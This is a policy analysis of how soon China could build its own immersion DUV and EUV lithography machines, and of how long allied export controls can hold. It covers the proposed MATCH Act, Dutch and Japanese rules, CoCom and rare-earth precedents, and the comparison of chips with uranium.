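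### Why other forecasts give earlier dates

In September 2026 analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expected China to be able to mass-produce immersion DUV machines within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to a summary of their note by the Hong Kong news service Now Finance. These dates are much earlier than the mid-2030s because UBS was forecasting volume production of the machines, whatever chips they can make. A machine good for 28 nm chips would count. ASML needed about six years to get from its first machine of that class, in 2009, to one suited to 7 nm. Adding six years to UBS's dates gives 2034 to 2037, almost the same as the range from the base rates.

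UBS doubted that China would have a true substitute for ASML's EUV machines within ten years. Its analysts judged from patents on light sources and lasers that China was where ASML had been in 2004, 15 years before large-scale production, a comparison also quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. At ASML's pace, China would reach large-scale production around 2041. Patents are public and easy to count, but a secret project may not file any, and a good patent doesn't guarantee that the machine will be reliable.

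China also doesn't need machines as good as ASML's. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese lithography would probably never compete with ASML's but could be "good enough for China". He thought this might take five, ten or 15 years. The export controls will stop holding China back once its machines are good enough for its own chipmakers, which could be well before anyone else would buy them.

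Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have DUV machines with no foreign parts and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Patel could therefore be right about EUV in 2030 even if China didn't begin large-scale production until the 2040s. His DUV forecast is bolder, because Chinese makers would have to replace every imported laser, lens and bearing within four years.

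RAND, an American research organisation, tried to avoid such ambiguity by setting exact thresholds. In late 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked the public whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and whether one would produce or sell EUV machines that could process at least 90 an hour before 2030. Both thresholds measure speed, which separates a production machine from a laboratory one. ASML's best immersion machines process about 330 wafers an hour.

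RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the public's answers with those of an expert workshop run by the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate, and both groups named much the same influences. But when the report came out in May 2026, only the DUV deadline had passed, and no Chinese firm was known to have met it. On a single question with the answer "no", whichever group gave the lower probability scores better. If the experts had said 2% and the public 5%, for example, the experts would have scored better, but that would be little evidence about which method to trust for 2030.

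### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It fills almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's is about the size of a school bus. The builders had tried to match ASML's dimensions and failed, so they made the machine much larger to get more power. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

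The prototype produces EUV light, and a state optics institute has integrated that light with the machine's mirrors. The prototype has not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware, so it is more than a light source but not yet a complete prototype. The next milestones are a pattern printed on a wafer and then a working chip.

The AI Futures Project matched the Shenzhen machine with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. That seems generous, because ASML's machines were ready for outside research centres and the Shenzhen machine hasn't left its laboratory. ASML's first working prototype, from 2001, may be a closer match. Production at 5 nm began 19 years after that prototype, and the same gap would move the forecast for China to 2044. The Shenzhen team also relied mainly on foreign parts, so even if its machine made a working chip, that wouldn't show that China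 could build a second machine from its own components.

The Chinese target is compatible with a date in the late 2030s. If the prototype printed a chip in 2030, its builders would have another seven to nine years to turn it into a machine that runs day and night in a factory.

### Five immersion machines

China is further along with immersion DUV machines. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them. "Mass production" here means about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a firm with links to Huawei. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026),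 a source told Reuters that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

ASML supplies roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, but 20 good machines would be a lot for China. They could do the immersion printing for about 90,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, by the rough calculation used earlier for ASML's machines. That is 50% more than SMIC's expected capacity for 2026. Even at a quarter of that speed, they would add more than a third to SMIC's capacity. Quality is the greater uncertainty, especially overlay, the alignment of layers. Aishengna has published no figures for overlay or speed.

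The only recent public figure for a Chinese machine's overlay error is 15 nm, about six times the 2.4 nm limit in the American rules. It is for an older type of DUV machine, for which SMEE won a government contract of about $16 million in December 2025. The Aishengna machine ought to be much better, since it reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with repeated exposures.

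SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026 for trials on their production lines. SMIC has been testing an earlier Yuliangsheng machine since 2025, but no factory is known to have accepted a Chinese immersion machine for production. Tom's Hardware suggests that the next sign of progress to look for is production wafers from one of these customers, with published speed and yield (the share of chips that work). JP Morgan analysts also stressed reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

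This news gives little reason to change the AI Futures Project's forecast, made a month earlier. The forecast had placed Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype level with ASML in 2007, two years before ASML shipped its first 28 nm-class machine in the line that later reached 7 nm. A Chinese equivalent in 2026 or 2027 would roughly fit that comparison. If SMIC were using Aishengna machines for its 7 nm chips by 2029, China would be moving much faster than ASML did.

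China's planners set a target in a 2015 roadmap of making immersion DUV machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Production reportedly started about a year and a half late, which is quite close for a ten-year target. The planners were much too optimistic about sales. They wanted Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, but in 2025 Chinese firms supplied 18% of all lithography equipment that chip plants in China bought, mostly for older chips and for packaging.

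SMEE had a 90 nm prototype in 2011. Tom's Hardware describes that line as in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project calls its sales negligible. Both accounts can be true. An executive at a Chinese equipment maker told Nikkei Asia that a customer had said its SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the plant.

### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a trade fair. The company claimed an output of more than 15 watts and said 90% of the components were Chinese. Its product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running. These are the company's own specifications, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the displayed machine was the model listed on the product page.

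ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). With the same mirrors and resist, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer. The site also reports that Langdao's source turns a little over 2% of the laser's power into EUV light. At 2%, an output of 600 watts would require a 30,000-watt laser, thirty times as powerful as Langdao's, and the machine would have to remove the extra heat and tin debris.

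A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has a brighter source, which reaches about 100 watts by a different method, an electrical discharge assisted by a laser. Even at that power, it would take six machines to do the work of one of ASML's. A commercial chipmaker would refuse to buy them, but a government might if the rest of the machine worked.

Langdao has reached only the first of the five achievements, and at low power. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output and long-term stability as the main remaining problems and puts mass production of the source three to five years away. Someone would still have to build a lithography machine around the source, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out. A good next step would be a source that delivers a few hundred watts for months inside such a machine.

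Langdao had reasons to publicise its source at this stage. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites interviews with two Korean professors about such announcements. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that prototypes attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He recalled the excitement a few years earlier over a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as he knew, had never gone into mass production.

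But scepticism about publicity can go too far. Public announcements exaggerate small projects and omit secret ones, so they are a poor guide to China's best work. The most advanced known project, in Shenzhen, became public through people who weren't supposed to talk about it, and its staff work under false names.

### What could make copying quicker than inventing

China already knows that extreme ultraviolet lithography works, as Soviet scientists knew that an atomic bomb would work once the Americans had exploded one. ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that experiment and many others. This saves them the years that ASML spent choosing between designs, but much less of the time it spent making the chosen design reliable. Zeiss's mirrors, for example, were slow to develop even though everyone knew the machine needed them.

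Recruited engineers can supply some of the knowledge that isn't published. From 2019 China offered foreign-trained chip experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Reuters's sources said the Shenzhen machine would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML staff. One recruit was Lin Nan, who had headed light-source technology at ASML. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, and his design now converts 3.42% of the laser's power into EUV light. According to Tom's Hardware, a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

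Former ASML engineers can help less with the mirrors, because Zeiss makes them. This may be why the Shenzhen team has made the most progress on the light source and has had the most trouble with the optics. The Changchun optics institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, but few people have polished EUV mirrors, and nearly all of them work in Germany.

In the meantime, foreign parts help the Shenzhen team, which has salvaged components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This teaches the team how the parts fit together, but it can't supply the hundreds of identical parts that a production line needs.

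The immersion machines have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that many of their critical components come from Japan, and that late deliveries limited 2026 output to about five machines. The site's report on Aishengna says outsiders don't know exactly which parts are Japanese. Lasers and lenses are the most likely. The best-known Chinese maker of lithography lasers has a prototype meant for 90 nm and 65 nm machines, generations behind what a 28 nm immersion machine requires. Allied governments could therefore still slow Aishengna down if they knew which parts to withhold.

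China has plenty of money for lithography. The third round of its national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is among its main targets. Chinese suppliers also know what the state wants, whereas ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they would invest and for years didn't know whether EUV would be profitable. But CSIS argues that much of the Chinese money goes to overlapping projects with political support and little technical promise. Some of China's own chip leaders seem to agree. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of several other firms called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. They reported breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics, but said that integrating them was a problem to solve by 2030, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. The merger of the SMEE and Yuliangsheng teams into Aishengna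 looks like a response to the complaint about fragmentation.

Customers may matter more than money, because a lithography machine improves when engineers run real wafers through it, find out what went wrong and adjust it, thousands of times over. TSMC, Intel and Samsung did this with ASML, and bought shares in the company to keep its EUV work going. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's gave them more working chips with less trouble. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic machine.

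The export controls have changed that calculation. SMIC and CXMT have kept testing domestic equipment even though the tests ruined a significant number of chips, according to Nikkei Asia. They also share the settings from their foreign machines to help local toolmakers tune domestic ones. Since the end of 2025, new plants have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The shift to domestic equipment started earlier in etching and thin-film deposition, and Chinese firms already supply more than 40% of the machines that the country's plants buy for those steps.

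When governments block an ASML machine, they limit China's 7 nm capacity now but give a Chinese chipmaker another reason to spend time fixing Aishengna's machines. For immersion DUV, this is the most persuasive argument for an early date, because the machines exist and the customers need them. The early 2030s seem at least as likely as the middle of the decade. The argument is weaker for EUV, because there is no machine yet for a chipmaker to test.

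But Chinese chipmakers may be weaker partners than ASML's were. TSMC's engineers could usually tell whether the lithography machine or some other step had spoiled a wafer. That is harder for a foundry that already loses many of its 7 nm chips, and such a foundry has fewer good wafers to experiment with. The controls also cover advanced machines for etching, deposition and measurement, which a plant needs before it can test EUV properly at 5 nm.

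Some Chinese researchers hope to avoid ASML's design. A group at Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, a ring 100 to 150 metres around. This could make the light powerful enough, but the mirrors, mask, stage and resist would be as difficult to make as before.

Artificial intelligence could speed up the work, which a forecast based on ASML's history doesn't account for. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and AI agents can already write and check much of that kind of software. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest more quickly. The AI Futures Project regards the size of this effect as one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast, since engineers would still have to polish mirrors and expose wafers. If software and simulation account for a third of the development time and AI makes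 that third ten times faster, ASML's 12 years from demonstration machine to 5 nm production would shrink to about eight and a half. On that schedule, China would reach 5 nm production in 2033 or 2034. AI would have to speed up the physical work as well for China to reach large-scale EUV production in the 2020s.

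## Keeping suppliers, allies and the home government committed

China may need until the late 2030s to build an EUV machine that a factory can rely on, but ASML could ship one as soon as it had a licence and an available machine. A control can therefore fail as soon as a government that can block the sale decides to allow it, even if the technology is as hard to copy as ever.

The Trust paid its suppliers, though Belgium kept asking for more. But the United States asks the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from selling to China, and doesn't compensate the companies for lost orders. Support at home is also uncertain. During 2026, the Trump administration approved sales of AI chips to China while members of Congress worked on a bill to block sales of more chipmaking machines to the country.

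### Dutch and Japanese controls

The American equipment rules of October 2022 put Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA at a disadvantage, because their Chinese customers could buy many similar machines from Tokyo Electron. American officials spent the following months asking Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

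Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Dutch rules on immersion lithography machines followed in September. Japan's list is broader because Japanese firms make machines for cleaning, coating and etching wafers as well as for lithography. Japan's rules apply to every destination outside a group of 42 friendly countries and regions, and the Dutch rules apply to exports outside the European Union. Neither set of rules names China. Officials in both countries decide case by case, so they can tighten or relax the controls without changing the law.

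The American rules depend on the customer as well as the machine. An American firm needs a licence to send even ordinary parts to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese lists cover particular kinds of machine, so a Chinese plant can buy anything that isn't listed unless an American rule covers it. Dutch and Japanese engineers could also keep repairing the plant's machines, which Americans could not do without a licence.

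This difference matters a great deal for machines that China already has. According to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a briefing from the Vandenberg Coalition, a Washington foreign-policy group, China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands that need constant servicing by ASML. In 2025 American officials negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines at Chinese plants. Congress was still trying to ban such work a year later, so the officials evidently didn't get all they wanted.

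Until now the United States has mostly relied on persuasion. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. It had some reason to be patient with the Dutch, who had just taken over the licensing of two older immersion models that only the American rules had covered. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States usually adopts a stricter control first, then gives the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. Many in Congress think the two countries have had enough time.

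### What ASML earns in China

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

China's share fell mostly because ASML's sales grew elsewhere. ASML's sales in 2025 were about €33 billion, so China brought in between €10 billion and €11 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for AI chips raised ASML's sales to a record €11.7 billion. At that pace, a fifth of a year's sales would be about €9.4 billion. ASML may therefore be earning nearly as much in China as before, and it has almost as much reason to lobby against new restrictions.

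ASML could afford to lose most of its sales in China, though. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which is most of what ASML earns there. In the third quarter the company made a net profit of €5 billion. While chipmakers elsewhere are building so many plants, ASML could sell them some of the machines that China couldn't buy. If the AI boom ended, the restriction would hurt ASML much more, and the company would press the Dutch government harder to relax it.

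ASML has to follow Dutch law whatever it earns in China, so China's share of its sales matters mainly because it affects which controls the Dutch government is willing to enact. The government restricted the most advanced machines even when ASML had fewer customers to replace the Chinese ones. It now objects to another country making the decision for it.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would restrict sales to China.

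One provision of the MATCH Act would ban the sale of certain "chokepoint" machines to anyone in China. The ban would cover immersion DUV machines even for plants making older chips, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The original bill would also have banned tools for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed the ban on those tools.

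The bill would also name five Chinese companies in law as restricted buyers: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC. Current rules mostly apply to individual plants. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that a company-wide rule would stop a company from moving machines from an old plant to an advanced one. Naming the companies in a statute would also prevent the Commerce Department from quietly removing them.

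Under the bill, ASML could no longer service machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. This restriction would probably do harm sooner than the bill's other provisions.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines through the foreign direct product rule. The United States could then fine a company that disobeyed, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk. ASML would be vulnerable because it makes its light sources in San Diego.

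Carrying out the last of those threats, cutting ASML off, would badly damage the American AI industry along with the Dutch one, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML, and Nvidia depends on TSMC. But the United States might never have to do it. When it restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union made it illegal for European companies to comply, and most of the large ones left Iran anyway. ASML would probably also obey the American rule while its government protested.

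The bill's 150-day period would also give Chinese firms time to stockpile. In 2022 officials thought six months' notice was too long for that reason, and this bill would give five, on top of the notice Chinese firms have had since April. ASML makes roughly 130 immersion machines a year, or more than 50 in 150 days. Not all of those would go to China, but Chinese buyers would have good reason to ask for them early and to stock up on spare parts.

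On 7 April 2026, China's government issued regulations that allow countermeasures when another country applies its laws beyond its borders in ways China considers unlawful, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. A company that obeyed the American rule could then face punishment in China.

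### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act had not become law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress expected to take up that month. If the president signed it on 31 December and the 150 days began then, the allies would have until 30 May 2027.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason. House Republicans had also tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification. The MATCH Act could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to chips, or pass because lawmakers wanted the rest of the defence bill.

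According to Stanciuc, support for it grew in November after news reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia makes no lithography machines, but the allegations made it easier to vote for any restriction on China.

Dutch opposition has hardened. In September the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). In late November his trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but that the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed. On 2 December Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch parliament wrote to warn American lawmakers that the restrictions could undermine the lead they were meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging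 US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then said he would appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

The European Union's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. He was not proposing to sell China EUV machines, but a government that adopts a rule under threat has little reason to enforce it eagerly. The United States relies on Dutch officials to notice when a machine or spare part goes to a plant that should not have it.

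### How CoCom fared

The United States has tried to hold such a coalition together before. In 1949 it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, with most of its NATO allies, and Japan later joined. The members met in Paris to agree which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was informal, with no treaty, and lasted until 1994.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, draws three lessons from it: the list of restricted goods grows, the rival gets many of them anyway, and the allies quarrel.

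CoCom's list grew because almost any advanced technology can help an army. In 1979 Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and the equipment, which had seemed harmless, caused a scandal in Washington. Members of Congress watched for such cases, so officials found it safer to restrict too much. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The chip controls have expanded similarly. The House text of the MATCH Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would require officials to look for new chokepoints every year, which would make further growth almost automatic.

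A longer list is harder to enforce. During the 1970s CoCom's members, including the United States, asked for thousands of exceptions a year. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were also looking for foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

CoCom may still have slowed the Soviet Union down. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and buying had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Mountain's estimate is much lower than the department's figures imply for the late 1970s, though the two may have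 measured different things. People who ran the controls and had secret information evidently could not agree on the size of the lead, let alone on how much of it CoCom had caused.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Soviet lag to how badly the Soviet economy used the technology it acquired. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology. Chinese companies have been much better at learning from foreign technology and selling products based on it. Controls as leaky as CoCom's would therefore probably delay China less than CoCom delayed the Soviet Union.

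The best-known quarrel concerned submarine propellers. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, and investigators traced the improvement to milling machines from Toshiba of Japan and control equipment from Kongsberg of Norway. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar machines. A supplier that suspects its competitors of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. This could easily happen with etching and coating machines, which several countries make. It is less of a danger with EUV machines, because only ASML makes them.

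A closer precedent for the MATCH Act's threat is President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding European companies to supply equipment that used American technology. The British and French governments ordered their companies to fulfil the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months. The Netherlands has less at stake in China's chip plants than European governments had in the pipeline, because they wanted the gas. But Reagan's failure shows that a country can lose such a dispute with its allies even when its legal threat is real.

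### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China can also put pressure on the countries that restrict it, most strongly through rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, and several of the metals go into the powerful magnets in car motors, disk drives and missiles.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. It issued few licences at first. In May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets. The United States answered by restricting chip-design software, among other things.

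Both sides then relented. By August the United States had allowed sales of the software and of Nvidia's H20, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. American officials had justified the restrictions on national security grounds, so trading some of them away gave China good reason to treat the rest as negotiable.

The next round began in late September, when the Commerce Department extended its Entity List to subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced that it would restrict five more rare earths and require licences for many goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would review applications involving chips at 14 nm or newer nodes case by case. In effect, China now had its own version of the foreign direct product rule and could apply it to the companies that the American controls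 depended on.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. They agreed to a truce in which China suspended its October rules for a year and the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries. China kept the April licensing system, which had already stopped production at a car factory.

The Dutch government had a similar experience that autumn, when it took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. The government feared that Nexperia's owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting, and European carmakers warned that they would soon have to halt production. In November the Dutch government suspended its order. Any Dutch minister considering a ban on servicing ASML's machines will remember how quickly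 China's response threatened European carmakers.

About a month after the truce, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 AI chip to approved Chinese buyers. The approvals that followed covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle. Another American department licensed these sales even though all four companies were on the Pentagon's list of firms that it alleges have Chinese military backing.

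Few of the approved chips arrived, and the November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad strained relations. China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the two countries' "common understandings".

China has also begun to restrict its own AI technology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Few American companies depend on non-public Chinese AI technology, so these controls would give China much less bargaining power than its controls on rare earths do.

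### Whether to sell China weaker chips

The H200 sales also divided people who agreed that China should not have the best chips. Huang, the best-known advocate of selling, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

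The argument for selling reasonably good Nvidia chips to China is that few Chinese companies would then switch to Huawei's. Developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and causes errors. Huawei would have fewer customers to find its chips' faults and less income to spend on correcting them, while Nvidia could put its Chinese profits into its next generation of chips. The United States could also still stop sales later.

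Opponents answer that China is short of computing power. If all 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved in six months were H200s, they would have provided about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. China would have had that computing power at once and kept it for years, even if the United States had later stopped selling.

The sales could in theory still leave China with less computing power. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes at least 12 million H100e in 2030. If competition from Nvidia reduced that output by a quarter, China would lose 3 million H100e in that year alone, more than three times what the approved chips would have added.

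But there is little sign that selling chips would have such an effect. Huawei's output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and it can sell every chip it makes, so losing some customers would not slow it down while others were waiting. The Chinese government has also kept most H200s out because it knows the risk of dependence. It can let in enough foreign chips to relieve the worst shortages and still reserve most of the market for Huawei.

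The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is not very strong for Nvidia either. Its licensed sales to China recently made up only about 2% of its data-centre revenue. They would matter more if China let in all the chips its companies want, but China would then also gain much more computing power.

The case for selling is better for chipmaking machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales to China only makes Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since China provides a fifth of ASML's revenue, but SMIC and CXMT did become much more willing to test Chinese machines once they could no longer count on foreign ones. The drawback is that every immersion machine ASML sells can make chips for many years, including AI chips at 7 nm.

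A chipmaking machine also leaves its seller with some control, because it needs ASML's engineers and parts to keep working well. The Dutch government could cut off that support in a crisis, whereas Nvidia can do little about a chip already running in a Chinese data centre. The MATCH Act would cut off the support immediately. Chinese plants would lose output in the first months, but once their own engineers had learned to maintain the machines, the allies could not use the same threat again.

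## Arguing whether chips are harder to replace than ore

Writers on AI policy often compare chips with uranium, but most have in mind the non-proliferation system of later decades rather than the Trust. That system uses export rules and international inspectors to track nuclear material from the mine onwards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison step by step. Miners dig ore, mills concentrate it, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, while foundries make chips and developers use them to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and governments can watch them.

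The match isn't exact, as they admit. An enrichment plant processes uranium, but a chip does the processing itself, so it is more like one of the plant's centrifuges, and a data centre is like the whole plant.

Whether chips are harder to replace than ore affects how much the Trust's failure proves about chip controls. The Trust tried to control ore. The later nonproliferation system concentrated on enrichment plants, because they determine a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Sastry and colleagues partly credit that system for how few countries have nuclear weapons. The chip controls cover both chips and the machines that make them, so they resemble the later system more than the Trust. But the Soviet Union supported the later system, while China has never agreed to the chip controls.

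Some proposals rely heavily on the comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and tracking their location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could use their control over chips to strengthen a future international AI agency. The paper adds that governments need not decide soon, which is true only if that control lasts until they decide.

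### Digging ore and copying machines

Uranium ore lies in many countries, and a government that controls the ground can send people to dig it, as the Soviet Union did in Saxony through Wismut, with mostly untrained miners. Untrained workers could not build an EUV machine. Even an army that captured a plant full of ASML's machines would soon need spare parts from several countries and help from the company's engineers.

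The number of suppliers differs too. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. If that company refuses a buyer, the buyer can't go to a competitor, and officials have only one company to watch. But the control may end if just one government changes its policy.

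People also argued in the 1940s that the necessary skills would be hard to reproduce. DuPont had just built the Hanford plutonium plant, and its president expected the Soviets to take at least four or five years to build an equivalent, but their first production reactor started after three.

EUV lithography machines are probably harder to replace than uranium ore was. A reactor needs very pure graphite and uranium, but none of its parts have to be smooth to within a few atoms, as an EUV machine's mirrors do. Nikon and Canon had made lithography machines for decades and still failed to bring an EUV machine to market. The 1945 precedent seems more relevant to immersion DUV machines, which a Chinese company has already begun to produce.

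### The comparison with rare earths

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, makes the fullest recent argument that the chip controls will last. He compares them with China's controls on rare earths and asks which would last longer if the United States and China both pushed theirs to the limit. He judges them on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and finds the American controls stronger on all five.

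Camba's account of minerals fits uranium well, though he doesn't discuss it. When a supplier cuts off a mineral, the price jumps, and mines that had been too expensive become worth opening. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, rare-earth prices rose about tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers. The US Geological Survey lists more than 200 American districts rich in rare earths, and the chemistry for refining them is decades old. A cut-off therefore hurts most at the start. The rush to control uranium similarly led governments to discover how much there was.

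He thinks chip controls regain their force with each new generation of chips, because a buyer who can't get the new ones falls behind again. He also argues that by buying weaker American chips, China helps pay for the research that keeps it dependent.

Events since January have weakened that last point. Nvidia was earning little in China even before it stopped selling the H200 there. American chips will keep improving, but with money from customers elsewhere. Camba also expected China's lack of good substitutes to limit its government's ability to refuse American chips, but the government kept most H200s out.

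He also treats emergency programmes unevenly. To show that the West could replace Chinese minerals quickly, he cites the synthetic-rubber programme of the 1940s and Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. But China can run emergency programmes too, and its lithography project is one. A better defence of his position is that Western firms would be rebuilding a refining industry they once had, whereas no Chinese firm has ever made an EUV machine that a factory could use.

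Camba says all this depends on the allies' cooperation. If they stopped cooperating, he thinks China would recover somewhat, but only for a time. The gains from buying machines would probably last longer, since an immersion machine that China bought during a brief lapse in cooperation could make chips for many years.

### How chips age

A country has to keep buying chips to keep its share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years' shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips never wore out. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, their share is 84%. A stockpile from before the controls therefore quickly loses importance. Uranium kept its value much better, and the oxide that Germany stored in barrels during the war could still be made into reactor fuel years later.

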